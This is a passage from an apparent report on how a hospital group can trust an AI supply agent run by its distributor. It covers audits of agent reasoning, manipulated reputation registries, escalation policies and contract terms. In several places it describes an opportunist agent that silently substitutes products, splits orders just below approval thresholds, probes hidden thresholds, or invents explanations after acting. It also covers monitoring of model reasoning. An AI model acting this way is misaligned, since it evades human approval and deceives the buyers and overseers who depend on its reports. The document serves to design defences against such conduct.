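An auditor can read the raw text without passing on rivals' prices. METR's experience suggests that the auditor should select transcripts by a simple rule, such as every shortage in March, and then test whether the set is complete. To test its own set, METR picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent action that had written each one, and found it for 93. The hospital's auditor could trace a sample of deliveries in the same way. The auditor could also question the agent, since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning about follow-up questions. If the agent has already shipped the goods, the auditor should treat its answers as leads to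 check, because the agent may be inventing an explanation afterwards.

A signed summary might read "Code A out of stock; approval rule applied; asked equipment desk at 09:25; no reply; order held." The group can check much of this, for example by asking the equipment desk whether anyone contacted it at 09:25. But the signature doesn't show that the summary describes what drove the decision.

The group can combine the last two. Suppose the supply agent signs 200 summaries a quarter across all the distributor's customers, and an auditor compares a random 20 with the raw reasoning and the order records. If 20 of the 200 contradict those records, the auditor has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only two do, the chance is about 19 per cent, so the group should ask for extra checks on large orders. This works only if the contract's record-keeping rules also cover the raw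 text.

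## Using records gathered by others

The hospital group's evidence so far comes from its own dealings with the distributor or from records the distributor agreed to provide. Suppose the distributor runs out of infusion sets, and the purchasing agent finds an online seller that the group has never used. The group has no receipts from this seller and no time to hire an assessor, but it may find ratings from the seller's other customers.

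### Reputation and trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reputation, a public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, a private threshold that one party sets for a particular task. The same history can therefore satisfy one buyer and not another. For example, a clinic that can return the wrong tubing and wait a day might accept a seller that the hospital group should refuse.

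Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose seller A accepts 1,000 orders, 100 of them for products in short supply. It satisfies the buyer in 99 per cent of the routine orders and 90 per cent of the shortage orders, which gives it a score of 98.1 per cent. Seller B turns away every order that looks difficult, fills 1,000 routine ones and scores 99 per cent. B has the higher score, although nobody has seen how it handles a shortage.

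One proposed remedy is to replace the single score with a set of signed credentials, each for a specific kind of work. The group could then check sellers for a credential that covers shortages, which seller B would not have.

### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard intended to give agents a public history. It specifies how to record their identities and customers' feedback on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep and no single owner can rewrite. Of its three registries, the first gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it, the second holds feedback, and the third is meant for independent checks of an agent's work.

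For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback entry on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They also retrieved the linked files, calculated what each entry cost to write, and gathered payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. They found no working version of the third registry, so their study covers the first two.

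| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with neither proof of payment nor a task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of writing one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
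| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Many of the registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum 53 per cent had never had a link to a file, and on Base 37 per cent. Owners who added a link after registering nearly always did so within a day, so the rest will probably stay empty.

The scores are also hard to interpret because the feedback field accepts almost any number. Customers used it for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, so an average across these uses doesn't measure anything in particular. Even the scores labelled "review" seem to mix five-point and hundred-point scales.

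The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which one extreme rating can move to any value. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the average to *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. A limit of 100 on each rating would stop this attack but not a slower one. Adding four ratings of 100 to four that average 80 raises the average to 90. Among the ratings that used a hundred-point scale, the typical agent needed only one extra top rating to pass 90.

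Fabricating or ruining a reputation therefore typically took one record and cost $0.0027 to $0.055. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in traceable payments, about 259 times the $0.0027 cost of an attack. The contract forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account.

To find false reviewers, often called Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first put money into each reviewer's account and flagged groups with the same source. A shared source suggests false reviewers but doesn't prove it, since a company that helps newcomers open accounts could be the first funder of many honest ones. The flagged reviewers didn't always inflate scores. For agents that also had feedback from unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged feedback typically lowered scores by 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

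The lack of evidence is the more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on guessing who owns an account. Some of the reviews may still be honest, since a real customer may not have bothered to attach a receipt. But on Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made a payment of the type x402 uses, so few of the others can have been paying customers unless they paid some other way.

OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an informal study posted on a research forum, found a similar pattern on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. About 95 per cent of agents had no clients, and agents rarely rated one another. One reader replied that most dealings may happen off the blockchain, where the registry wouldn't show them. That is a fair objection to using the data to measure how much agents trade, but a buyer who has only the registry still can't see any dealings outside it.

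An opportunist can buy a good score for a few cents or less, so the score is no better evidence than a free declaration, and the hospital group should leave its estimate unchanged.

### The proposed repairs

ERC-8004's designers expected others to build systems that filter the reviewers, and did not intend the plain average to be a finished rating. They also warned about false identities. An earlier draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, required each reviewer to have a signed authorisation from the agent being reviewed. The designers admitted that this would only partly help. An agent's owner could still authorise its own false reviewers. The version Xiong and colleagues studied has no such requirement.

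They propose six changes:

1. Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide placeholders from searches.
2. Give each label a fixed unit and range, and add a standard label for overall ratings.
3. Use a median or a trimmed average, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
4. Require proof of a payment or task, or at least count the records with and without proof separately.
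5. Make feedback more expensive as its influence grows, for example through a deposit that a false reviewer would lose.
6. Group accounts that appear to have the same owner, and limit the influence of each group.

The third change would help less than it seems, because most agents have few ratings. An attacker can control a median by adding about as many ratings as there are honest ones. Rated agents on Base had 4.3 records on average, so an attacker would typically need to add about five, for less than two cents in total. The third change would be effective only in combination with the sixth.

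Proof of payment would help more, but a seller can pay itself through an accomplice and lose only the transaction fees. It also wouldn't show what happened in a shortage. The hospital group would learn more from a few other hospitals that have bought from the seller. Those hospitals could share the receipts that both agents signed, without the prices, and say which orders involved a shortage. In the discussion of OB-David's study, a reader made a similar case for small groups, such as a consortium of businesses, whose members can verify one another's records.

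### Why a reputation can restrain an opportunist

If every record is true and later buyers can read it, a record can affect how an agent behaves as well as what buyers know about it. David Kreps and Robert Wilson explained how in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). In their example, a chain store faces a possible competitor in each of several towns. A price war costs the chain more than yielding, so everyone expects it to yield in the last town. It then has nothing to gain by fighting in the town before that, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

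Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the chain enjoys fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight in the early towns, because giving in would show that it doesn't enjoy fighting. Competitors expect this and stay away until few towns remain.

The same reasoning applies to a supply agent with two buyers left, if the second can see how the agent treated the first. Suppose each buyer starts with a probability of 0.7 that the agent always asks first, and needs a probability of 0.8 that it will ask this time. An opportunist won't ask the last buyer. With the first buyer, it asks about 58 per cent of the time, since a clean record may win it the second order. The first buyer can therefore expect the agent to ask with probability

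0.7 + 0.3 × 0.583 ≈ 0.875,

and should coordinate. If the agent asks, the second buyer's probability rises to 0.7/0.875 = 0.8, which is just enough. An opportunist that asked more often would make its clean record too weak to persuade the second buyer.

With *n* buyers left, the first buyer needs a starting probability of only 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> that the agent always asks, or about 0.11 when *n* is ten. This works only if later buyers see the record, honest deals earn the agent something, and it cares enough about future orders. The restraint disappears with the last buyer, so the hospital group should ask how many future customers will learn what happened to its order.

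Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989) gives a more general result. A long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. If the opponents see any chance, however small, that the player is a type that always acts as it would most like others to expect, a patient enough player earns almost as much as if it could bind itself to act that way.

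The proof limits how many buyers can decline. Suppose buyers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent is the type that always asks. A buyer declines only if it thinks the probability that the agent will ask is below 0.8. If the agent asks anyway, the probability that it is the type that always asks rises by a factor of more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. After 21 such increases that probability would exceed 1, so at most 20 buyers will decline, and it is worthwhile for a patient agent to wait for the others.

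The count relies on buyers seeing what the agent does even when they decline, but a hospital that refuses a joint reorder never learns whether the agent would have asked. A good new seller may therefore get no chance to prove itself unless some buyers try it with small orders.

### Why a reputation can fade

Later buyers often can't see exactly what an agent did. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson studied this case in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004).

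Suppose buyers learn only whether the delivered tubing was usable. If the agent asks, 5 per cent of deliveries are unusable, because buyers also make mistakes. If it doesn't ask, 25 per cent are. A buyer that is 99 per cent sure the agent is the type that asks will still be about 95 per cent sure after an unusable delivery. The agent can therefore get away with a silent substitution, and a better reputation makes this easier. But if it does this often, the unusable deliveries add up and buyers work out its type.

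Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that such a reputation can't last forever. Their result has three main conditions. Buyers see only noisy signals, so no single signal proves what the agent did. Buyers can still learn the agent's usual conduct if they collect enough signals. And the agent would gain in the short run by behaving differently from its reputation.

This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine, because a patient agent may profit from its reputation for a long time before that reputation fades. But years of excellent ratings are not a reason for the hospital group to stop checking a seller. Scanning product codes at the loading bay also helps, because it makes the signal less noisy and substitutions harder to hide.

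In all three models, the player keeps its name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, consider an agent that can cheat and start again under a new one. In their model, a good reputation brings the agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to take. Suppose a selling agent earns 5 per cent of the value of its orders each month, could take 30 per cent by cheating, and would pay $10,000 to start again. Cheating earns it more that month if

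0.30*v* − 10,000 > 0.05*v*,

where *v* is the value of the month's orders. This is true once *v* exceeds $40,000. The future income it would lose may still keep it honest, but that loss is small if a new name can quickly attract customers.

### What a count of refusals leaves out

To catch a seller that takes only easy work, the hospital group could ask how many orders it turned away, but a refusal can be a good sign, and the count doesn't distinguish good refusals from bad ones. Suppose two sellers each refused six of their last hundred orders. One refused buyers that hadn't paid for earlier deliveries, while the other dropped small hospitals whenever a larger one offered more.

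Researchers study this problem as indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In the theory, eight rules known as the "leading eight" can sustain cooperation when everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Under all eight, refusing to help someone with a bad reputation doesn't harm one's own.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Christian Hilbe and colleagues tested these rules in simulated populations where each member kept its own opinion of the others, saw only some of their encounters and sometimes misjudged what it saw. Most of the eight rules were no longer stable. Even when one became established, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

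Disagreements spread because people judge a refusal by what they think of the person refused. Suppose a clinic doesn't pay the seller, so the seller refuses its next order. The hospital group doesn't know about the debt, so it marks the seller as unreliable and refuses to deal with it. Another hospital, which knows the seller is reliable, sees the group's refusal and marks the group as unfair.

A useful record of refusals would identify the buyer, the order and the reason, with evidence for the reason, such as an unpaid invoice. If the seller is not free to name its customers, someone who can see the names could sort the refusals into categories, and the group should ignore any refusal that nobody can explain.

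### Gossip among AI agents

Recent experiments have tested whether language-model agents can use reputation when nobody keeps a central score. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a donation game, in which one agent can give up some of its own payoff so that another gains more. The recipient can't return the favour later, so a self-interested agent has a reason to give only if others will hear about it and treat it better. The agents share their judgements as public gossip. According to a summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip can sustain cooperation among such agents when each reads the others' messages before acting.

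Because agents don't reliably look for information unprompted, the hospital group should tell its purchasing agent where to look for such reports and when.

The agents in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) gossip privately. After each interaction, an agent assesses how satisfied it is and decides whether to tell anyone. If it does, it chooses a listener using its own records of relationships and reputations. A buyer new to a market might therefore be among the last to hear about a bad seller. The researchers instructed the agents to assess their satisfaction, so the study doesn't show that commercial agents would warn one another unprompted.

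People also act on gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites a 2007 experiment in which participants relied on third-party reports even when those were noisy. Relying on reports is useful if they are mostly honest, but a seller's rival gains from a false complaint, and sending one takes almost no effort. The group should treat an unsupported report as a reason to check the seller, and adjust its estimate only slightly until it has seen evidence.

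### When the same name covers a different agent

Even a true and complete history may describe an agent that no longer exists. An ERC-8004 identity, like an Agent Card, can stay the same when the operator replaces the model. A developer raised this objection in the forum discussion *ERC-8004*. The reply was that a service can prove which model it uses through attestation or by having others rerun its work, and that buyers can otherwise rely on reputation. But relying on reputation doesn't answer the objection, because the reputation belongs to the name and stays with it when the model changes.

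The operator can also change, because the owner of an ERC-8004 identity can transfer it. A dishonest seller could therefore buy a name with a good history. The registry shows the new owner's account, but not necessarily which company controls it. Gatta and colleagues call the registered name a protocol identity and distinguish it from an economic identity, which ties the agent to someone who can be held responsible.

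Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues for an identity that links an agent's operator, model or software version, authority and past behaviour. The hospital group could then see which of these had changed.

| What has changed | What the old history still shows | What the group should check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How the operator supervises its agents and handles complaints | What the new model does in a shortage |
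| The instructions | How the model tends to behave where the instructions are the same | Any rule about substitution, asking or late orders |
| The operator | Very little | Who the new operator is and how its other agents have behaved |
| Only the name | Everything, if the group can connect the two names | Whether the operator has left a bad record behind |

A simple calculation shows how quickly a history loses its value. Suppose five clean shortages have raised the group's probability that an agent asks first to 0.96. The distributor then replaces the model. The group thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the change has made the old record irrelevant, in which case it would return to its starting estimate of 0.7. Its new probability is

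0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.88,

which is enough to coordinate. After a second such change without any new evidence, the probability falls to about 0.83, and after a third to about 0.79, just below the 0.8 the group needs. The 30 per cent is a guess, and the group should use a lower figure for a minor update and a higher one for a new model family.

These changes may have the advantage of giving the distributor a reason to test each version before release. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson concluded that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing doubt about the player's type. If buyers know that each new model may behave differently, the distributor has to keep earning its reputation.

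The group should treat good and bad records differently. A good record loses value as the agent changes, but a breach also reflects on the operator, so replacing the model or the name shouldn't erase it. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, takes a similar approach. An agent could link its identities on several blockchains to a main one and would benefit from their good records only while the links were active. Penalties would stay with the main identity even after the agent removed a link.

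That works only if the operator can't easily create another main identity. The group should therefore look up the registered company behind the online seller's agent and search for complaints against the company under every name it has used. If the group can't find a company, it should treat the seller as new, even if the agent has a long history.

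## Matching escalation policies across the boundary

A supply agent that always asks before it substitutes can still cause a loss if the hospital group's rules for answering don't fit the agent's rules for asking. The Friday-evening shortage described at the start came from a similar mismatch. The two organisations can find most of these mismatches in advance by comparing their policies part by part.

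### The parts of an escalation policy

An escalation policy has five parts. For the two agents, they might look like this:

| Part | Purchasing agent | Supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An order above $5,000, a change of product or a new contract term | A product code that differs from the order, a discount above 5 per cent or a new contract term |
| Person or body addressed | The equipment nurse for products, the purchasing manager for money and terms | The hospital's equipment desk for products, its own sales manager for discounts and terms |
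| Time allowed | Four hours | 30 minutes |
| Action while waiting | Holds the order | Reserves the stock, then releases it when the time runs out |
| What it tells the counterpart | Nothing | When the offer lapses |

The first row alone, which is most of what a published card covers, would not reveal the clash between four hours and 30 minutes.

The second row needs a separate check, because a question can reach the right address without reaching a person. tianpan.co's *The escalation path that routes back to the agent* (2026), an engineering blog post, describes a team that began sending questions to a queue staffed only by people. Another team later put an agent on the queue to sort the tickets. The monitoring still showed a 100 per cent success rate, because every escalation created a ticket, but it didn't measure how many tickets a person saw. The path is harder to trace when it runs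 through a vendor's software, which may pass the question back to the first company's tools. Each side should therefore name a staffed desk and occasionally send it a test question.

### Ten orders of $4,990

The purchasing agent refers every order above $5,000 to a manager. In one week it places ten orders of $4,990 with the distributor, committing the group to $49,900 without any human seeing the orders. The supply agent may not have planned this. If its operator rewards quick confirmations, it may offer smaller lots because the group accepts them at once.

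Every entry in the group's log is correct, since no single order needed approval. The problem appears only when someone adds up the orders or looks at their sizes. If 2 per cent of the group's orders normally fall between $4,900 and $5,000, a month of 40 orders should contain about one in that range. Ten would strongly suggest that something is fitting the orders to the approval threshold.

A cumulative limit counts everything the agent has committed to one counterpart over a period. With a limit of $20,000 in any seven days, the first four orders pass because they total $19,960, and the fifth goes to the manager. A limit that reset every Monday would be weaker, because the agent could commit $20,000 on Sunday and another $20,000 the next day. Even the rolling limit allows $20,000 every week, so the group also needs a quarterly limit. Both limits should cover every copy of the purchasing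 agent and every agent the distributor runs.

The group can count orders without the distributor's help, but the distributor may have shipped the first four by the time the fifth reaches the manager. The two sides can agree to treat orders for the same product in the same week as one commitment, which the group may cancel until the manager answers. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar clearance period, in which principals can intervene before a transaction takes effect. Since a delay could leave a ward without tubing, the agreement should exempt small emergency orders.

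### An approval that nobody gave

The purchasing agent asks for a lower price, and the supply agent offers one if the group gives up its right to return the sets. Each agent's policy requires it to send a new term to a human unless a human has already approved it. Neither agent asks anyone about the clause, because the purchasing agent assumes that the distributor's managers approved it and that it is therefore standard, while the supply agent assumes that the hospital's purchasing manager approved the acceptance.

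The logs look fine when read separately, because one contains "standard supplier term" and the other "accepted by customer". Together they contain an offer and an acceptance but no approval by a named person. A receipt signed by both agents wouldn't supply that approval, since it would show only that the agents agreed.

The two sides can prevent this with approval tokens. A token is a signed statement that a particular person approved a particular term. It contains the person's role, a hash of the exact wording, the order number and an expiry time, and it can be used only once. For any term outside an agreed list, neither agent may commit until it has a token from each side. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before they commit, which would give the approvers a text to check.

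An approval can also go out of date. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the figure should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authorisation only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Both agents should therefore check, at the moment they commit, that each token is still valid.

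The token must also distinguish the person who decided from the software that sent the decision. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) proposes this separation and ties each change to the request that authorised it. Okutomi calls the draft intentionally incomplete, and it doesn't define a message format that the two organisations could adopt.

### A four-hour answer to a 30-minute offer

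The supply agent offers 400 sets of code B and keeps the offer open for 30 minutes. The purchasing agent asks the equipment nurse, who answers within four hours. If her answers are spread evenly over that time, only one in eight arrives before the offer lapses. Asking a second nurse at the same moment would raise the share to about 23 per cent, if the two answer independently.

The group's log shows a question at 10:00 and an approval at 13:10. The distributor's log shows an offer at 10:00 and the release of the stock at 10:30. Neither log shows a breach, and each organisation can reasonably blame the other for being slow or impatient. After a few lost orders, staff at the hospital may tell the purchasing agent to accept first and ask afterwards, which would remove the safeguard.

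A shared hold state is a better remedy. An agent that refers a question to a human sends its counterpart a hold message stating the order line, the role of the person deciding and the deadline for an answer. Once the counterpart confirms, neither agent may change that line, and the offer stays open. Both agents log the hold under the same number. They also need a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. For tubing, the safe rule is for the distributor to release the stock and ship nothing. An MPAC coordinator could manage the hold, since it can already freeze part of an order.

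Holds cost the distributor money because another hospital may want the same sets. A buyer could also place holds with five distributors and then choose the cheapest. The contract can limit how many holds a buyer has open at once, or charge for each hold after the first hour. A two-hour hold would give the nurse enough time to answer in half of cases.

### A proposed standard for asking a human

Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a standard procedure and message for these questions. The document is an individual IETF draft, and the version of 30 June 2026 expires on 30 December. An escalation under it works as follows:

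1. A trigger fires. It may be a rule that requires approval, a doubt that the agent has declared, or a budget that has run out.
2. Separate software marks the session as pending and blocks all further changes.
3. The software sends a signed request to the first person on an ordered list, and moves to the next if that person doesn't answer in time.
4. The person can approve the action, approve it with conditions, choose a different action, end the session or ask for more time. A sixth answer authorises extra resources.
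5. If nobody answers, the software does what the operator specified in advance. It may not approve high-value actions automatically.

Sato contrasts this with CHEQ, an earlier draft protocol in which the agent chooses whether to ask for confirmation. An opportunist could avoid confirmation under CHEQ by not asking. Sato's separate software doesn't give the agent that choice, and for several triggers it may not wait for the agent to admit any doubt.

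*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a companion draft, covers the records. For each escalation, the log contains the trigger, the decision and how many seconds the decision took. The hospital group could use these times to check whether its nurse answers within four hours. The software also alerts auditors when nobody on the list has answered, when it has approved something automatically, or when a session contains three or more escalations. None of these alerts would catch the ten orders of $4,990, because no escalation took place.

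The proposal doesn't yet provide the shared hold. Sato lists the transfer of a pending state between organisations as an open issue and postpones the question of what people owe when they fail to respond. The group and the distributor would have to settle both in their contract.

### How much of a policy to disclose

To plan a delivery, the supply agent needs to know which orders will wait for a human and for how long. But if the group publishes its $5,000 threshold, an opportunist will know to offer $4,990. Similarly, a buyer that knows the distributor's agent can grant a 5 per cent discount without a manager will ask for 4.9 per cent every time.

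Existing proposals tend to hide parts of the escalation policy from agents. Sato hides the list of approvers from the agent that triggered the question, so the agent learns only that its action is pending. Reid and colleagues discuss automatic pauses for agents that overuse a shared resource, and advise operators to hide the triggers so that agents cannot game them.

| | Full publication | Categories only | Disclosure to a neutral party |
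|---|---|---|---|
| What the counterpart learns | Every trigger, figure and time limit | "Large orders, product changes and new terms go to a person, who answers within four hours" | Where the two policies clash |
| Use for planning | Best | Good enough for most orders | Good for setting up the policies, poor for a new kind of case |
| Use to an opportunist | It can stay just below every threshold | It has to search for the figures | Little, if the neutral party limits the number of questions |
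| Cost | None | Some orders wait unexpectedly | Fees, and another organisation that must keep the figures secret |

Other agents can soon infer a hidden approval threshold from delays, because orders below it go through at once and orders above it wait. An opportunist that knows the threshold is between $1,000 and $11,000 can find it to within $10 in ten offers by halving the range each time. A neutral party that answered unlimited questions about whether an order needs approval would reveal the threshold just as quickly.

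The group should therefore prefer rules that work even when everyone knows them. An opportunist can learn from a published cumulative limit how much it can sell without review, but the group has already decided that it can bear that amount. Random checks also work when published. If the purchasing agent refers one in ten of its smaller orders to the manager, there is about a 65 per cent chance that the manager sees at least one of the ten orders of $4,990. At one in five, the chance is about 89 per cent. The checks also delay some harmless orders.

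For tubing, disclosing categories is probably the best choice. The group can tell the distributor which kinds of decision go to a person, that person's role, the usual response time and how the hold works. It can keep the dollar figure private, but it should set its limits as if the distributor knew the figure. A neutral party is worth paying for when the policies themselves are confidential, for example because the distributor's triggers depend on its margins.

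### When an agent suspects its counterpart

Suppose a delivery note lists code B, but the purchasing agent has no approval token for it. The agent could ask the supply agent to explain, which is quick and will often clear up an honest mistake. But the question would also alert an opportunist that the group has noticed, and agents don't always act on a warning from another agent. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents had concerns but wrote that they had no way to report them. The group should therefore give its agent an address for such reports and a rule for when to use it.

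The first report should go to a person at the hospital group. A person should normally decide whether to message the distributor's managers, because doing so can damage the relationship and the evidence may include confidential data. The contract should name a contact at the distributor whom the group can reach without going through the supply agent. If a lorry is about to leave, the purchasing agent could be allowed to write to that contact directly, but only to ask them to hold the delivery.

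The message should include the order, the delivery note and any signed receipts, and state that the group has found no approval. It shouldn't claim that the supply agent meant to deceive anyone. A useful rule from Sato bans urgent language and evaluative adjectives in requests to approvers. It allows "This action will delete the booking record", but not with "unfortunately" added.

How sure the agent should be depends on what a report costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for an agent that can either act or ask a human. Let *c* be the cost of asking and *w* the larger cost of acting wrongly. The agent should act only if its probability of being right is at least

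1 − *c*/*w*.

Suppose a missed substitution costs the group $2,000 and an internal check costs $50. The purchasing agent should tell its own side if it thinks there is at least a 2.5 per cent chance that something is wrong. If contacting the distributor costs $500 in staff time and goodwill, the group should do so only when the probability of a breach is above 25 per cent.

Most alarms will be false if breaches are rare. Suppose ten of 2,000 deliveries contain an unapproved substitute. The agent flags nine of those and 5 per cent of the clean deliveries, which is about 100 more. About 8 per cent of its alarms are then real, which is enough to justify an internal check but not a message to the distributor. If someone at the hospital then compares the flagged notes with the orders and clears 90 of the 100 false alarms, nine of the remaining 19 are real, or about 47 per cent. At that point the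 group should contact the distributor.

Too many alarms also wear out the people who receive them. In one of Sato's examples, a procurement agent asks for 47 approvals in 90 minutes, and the approver's time per decision falls from 45 seconds to under three seconds. The software then stops accepting approvals from that person for half an hour. Sato warns that an attacker could trigger this pause by sending many trivial questions. A supply agent could exhaust the equipment nurse in the same way, so the group should count the questions from each counterpart and have a second person available.

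Other customers may need to know about a breach. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing an environment require one another to report incidents, because otherwise each may have to discover the same failure for itself. The group should report a breach only after a person has confirmed it, since a false report to other hospitals is much harder to take back than a false alarm inside the group.

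### Do agents stop and ask?

Recent tests suggest that agents are poor at deciding when to ask a human for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents a tool for asking questions and sets them coding and database tasks with missing information or ambiguous or contradictory requests. With complete information, models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4 to 24 per cent. The benchmark also measures whether an agent asks too many questions, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on a score that includes this measure improved its judgement about when to ask.

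DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models differ greatly in how readily they refer decisions to a human. They had eight models predict outcomes such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how often a simple prediction rule was right. Each model then chose to act on its prediction or refer the decision to a human. GPT-5-mini referred half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53 per cent, and fewer when it was higher. GPT-5-nano still referred half at 91 per cent. Model size didn't predict these differences. Replacing the supply agent's model could therefore change how often it refers decisions.

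Clear instructions helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, it made the better choice in 76 per cent of cases, up from 65, and with more reasoning it reached 87 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved until it had both this ratio and time to reason, which raised its score from 62 to 79 per cent. After training on worked examples of how to calculate the better choice, it made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision it hadn't seen in training. But the calculation needs an accuracy figure, and when the researchers left that out, the trained model made one up and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

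Neither study tests exactly what the hospital group needs to know. The agents in the studies had to judge whether they lacked information or were likely to be wrong, whereas the supply agent has a written rule that requires approval. This rule may be easier to follow, but a late order or a nurse who doesn't answer gives the agent a reason to break it. The distributor could test this with 100 simulated shortages that include such pressures. Even if the agent asked for approval every time, its true failure rate in similar cases could be as high as about 3 per cent.

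When a product code changes, the short program that blocks the release could also send the question to the equipment desk and start the hold. The agent's judgement would then matter mainly for cases no rule describes, such as a new connector under an old code. Those cases are closer to what the two studies tested.

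## Setting terms when doubt remains

After these checks, the hospital group may still estimate a 0.7 probability that the supply agent asks first, below the 0.8 it needs. The group can decline the joint reorder or negotiate terms that reduce its losses if it guesses wrong.

### A deposit payable on breach

Suppose the distributor pays $25,000 into an account that a neutral party controls, and the group receives the money if the supply agent substitutes a product without asking. The group's loss from dealing with an opportunist falls from $40,000 to $15,000, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to

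15/(10 + 15) = 0.6.

The group can now coordinate. Its expected gain is 0.7 × $10,000 − 0.3 × $15,000 = $2,500, although it has learned nothing new about the agent.

Like the penalty for a false declaration, the deposit may deter an opportunist. Suppose silent substitutions would earn it $20,000 over the quarter, and the group detects the breach and collects the $25,000 deposit with probability *d*. Substituting then costs the opportunist $25,000*d* on average, which is more than it earns if *d* is above 0.8. In that case it does better by asking, and the group gains $10,000 from either type of agent. If *d* is lower, the opportunist can treat the deposit as a fee and keep substituting.

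A low *d* also leaves the group with more of the loss. If the group collects only half the time, its average loss from an opportunist is $27,500 and its threshold is about 0.73, so with a belief of 0.7 it should decline. At that belief, it breaks even when it collects two-thirds of the time. If it collects between two-thirds and 80 per cent of the time, the joint reorder is worthwhile even though an opportunist would still substitute.

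A deposit of $40,000 that always paid out would cover the whole loss, so the group could deal with anyone. But it would tie up more of an honest distributor's money, and it would give the group less reason to inspect deliveries and more to gain from a false claim.

The money at risk belongs to the distributor, and the model that runs the supply agent loses nothing. The distributor therefore has to turn the incentive into instructions, tests or software. Because of the specification-execution gap, the distributor can fail at this and lose the deposit even if it meant to comply.

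### Limits, escrow and approval of single steps

The group could also limit what the supply agent can affect. A useful limit removes a larger share of the loss than of the gain. Ordering half as much of everything halves both, so the threshold stays at 0.8. But suppose most of the possible loss is in intensive care, where the pumps accept only one connector. If the group leaves intensive care out of the joint reorder, it might gain $8,000 or lose $12,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.6. The group can limit information in the same way, for example by sharing its total demand but not which wards are running short.

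With escrow, a third party holds the group's payment until staff have inspected the delivery. If $15,000 of the $40,000 loss is money paid for unusable sets, escrow cuts the loss to $25,000 and the threshold to about 0.71. That is still slightly too high for a group with a belief of 0.7, because escrow doesn't cover emergency supplies or cancelled treatments. The distributor also needs protection, such as a date on which it receives the money unless the group has reported a specific fault.

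Whoever holds the payment must check the evidence. The marketplace's agent failed to do this in the escrow dispute from the Salesforce-led study. The hospital group should make payment depend on its loading-bay scan.

Requiring approval for individual steps lets the group commit to a deal gradually. The supply agent can reserve stock without approval, because a reservation is easy to cancel, but it needs a signed approval to load a different product code. Suppose the short program that blocks the release stops nine in ten silent substitutions and misses only those where the part changed but its code did not. The loss then falls to $4,000. If answering the agent's questions costs the group $1,000 a quarter in staff time, the gain drops to $9,000, the loss rises to $5,000, and the threshold is about 0.36. The nine-in-ten figure is a guess, but blocking a substitution also has an advantage over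 compensation, because the wards get tubing they can use.

### What a trial order shows

A small trial order limits the loss, but it often reveals little about the agent's type, because an opportunist can behave well until the large order arrives.

Suppose the group plans four orders, worth $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000, and will stop buying after any breach. The distributor earns 5 per cent on each order and could take another 20 per cent by substituting. If an opportunist substitutes on the first order, it earns $2,500 and loses the later orders. If it fills the first three honestly and substitutes on the last, it earns $7,500 in ordinary margins and $16,000 from the substitution. Both types of agent would therefore fill the first three orders honestly, and the group's belief should stay at 0.7. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) calls this pattern "last-mile betrayal".

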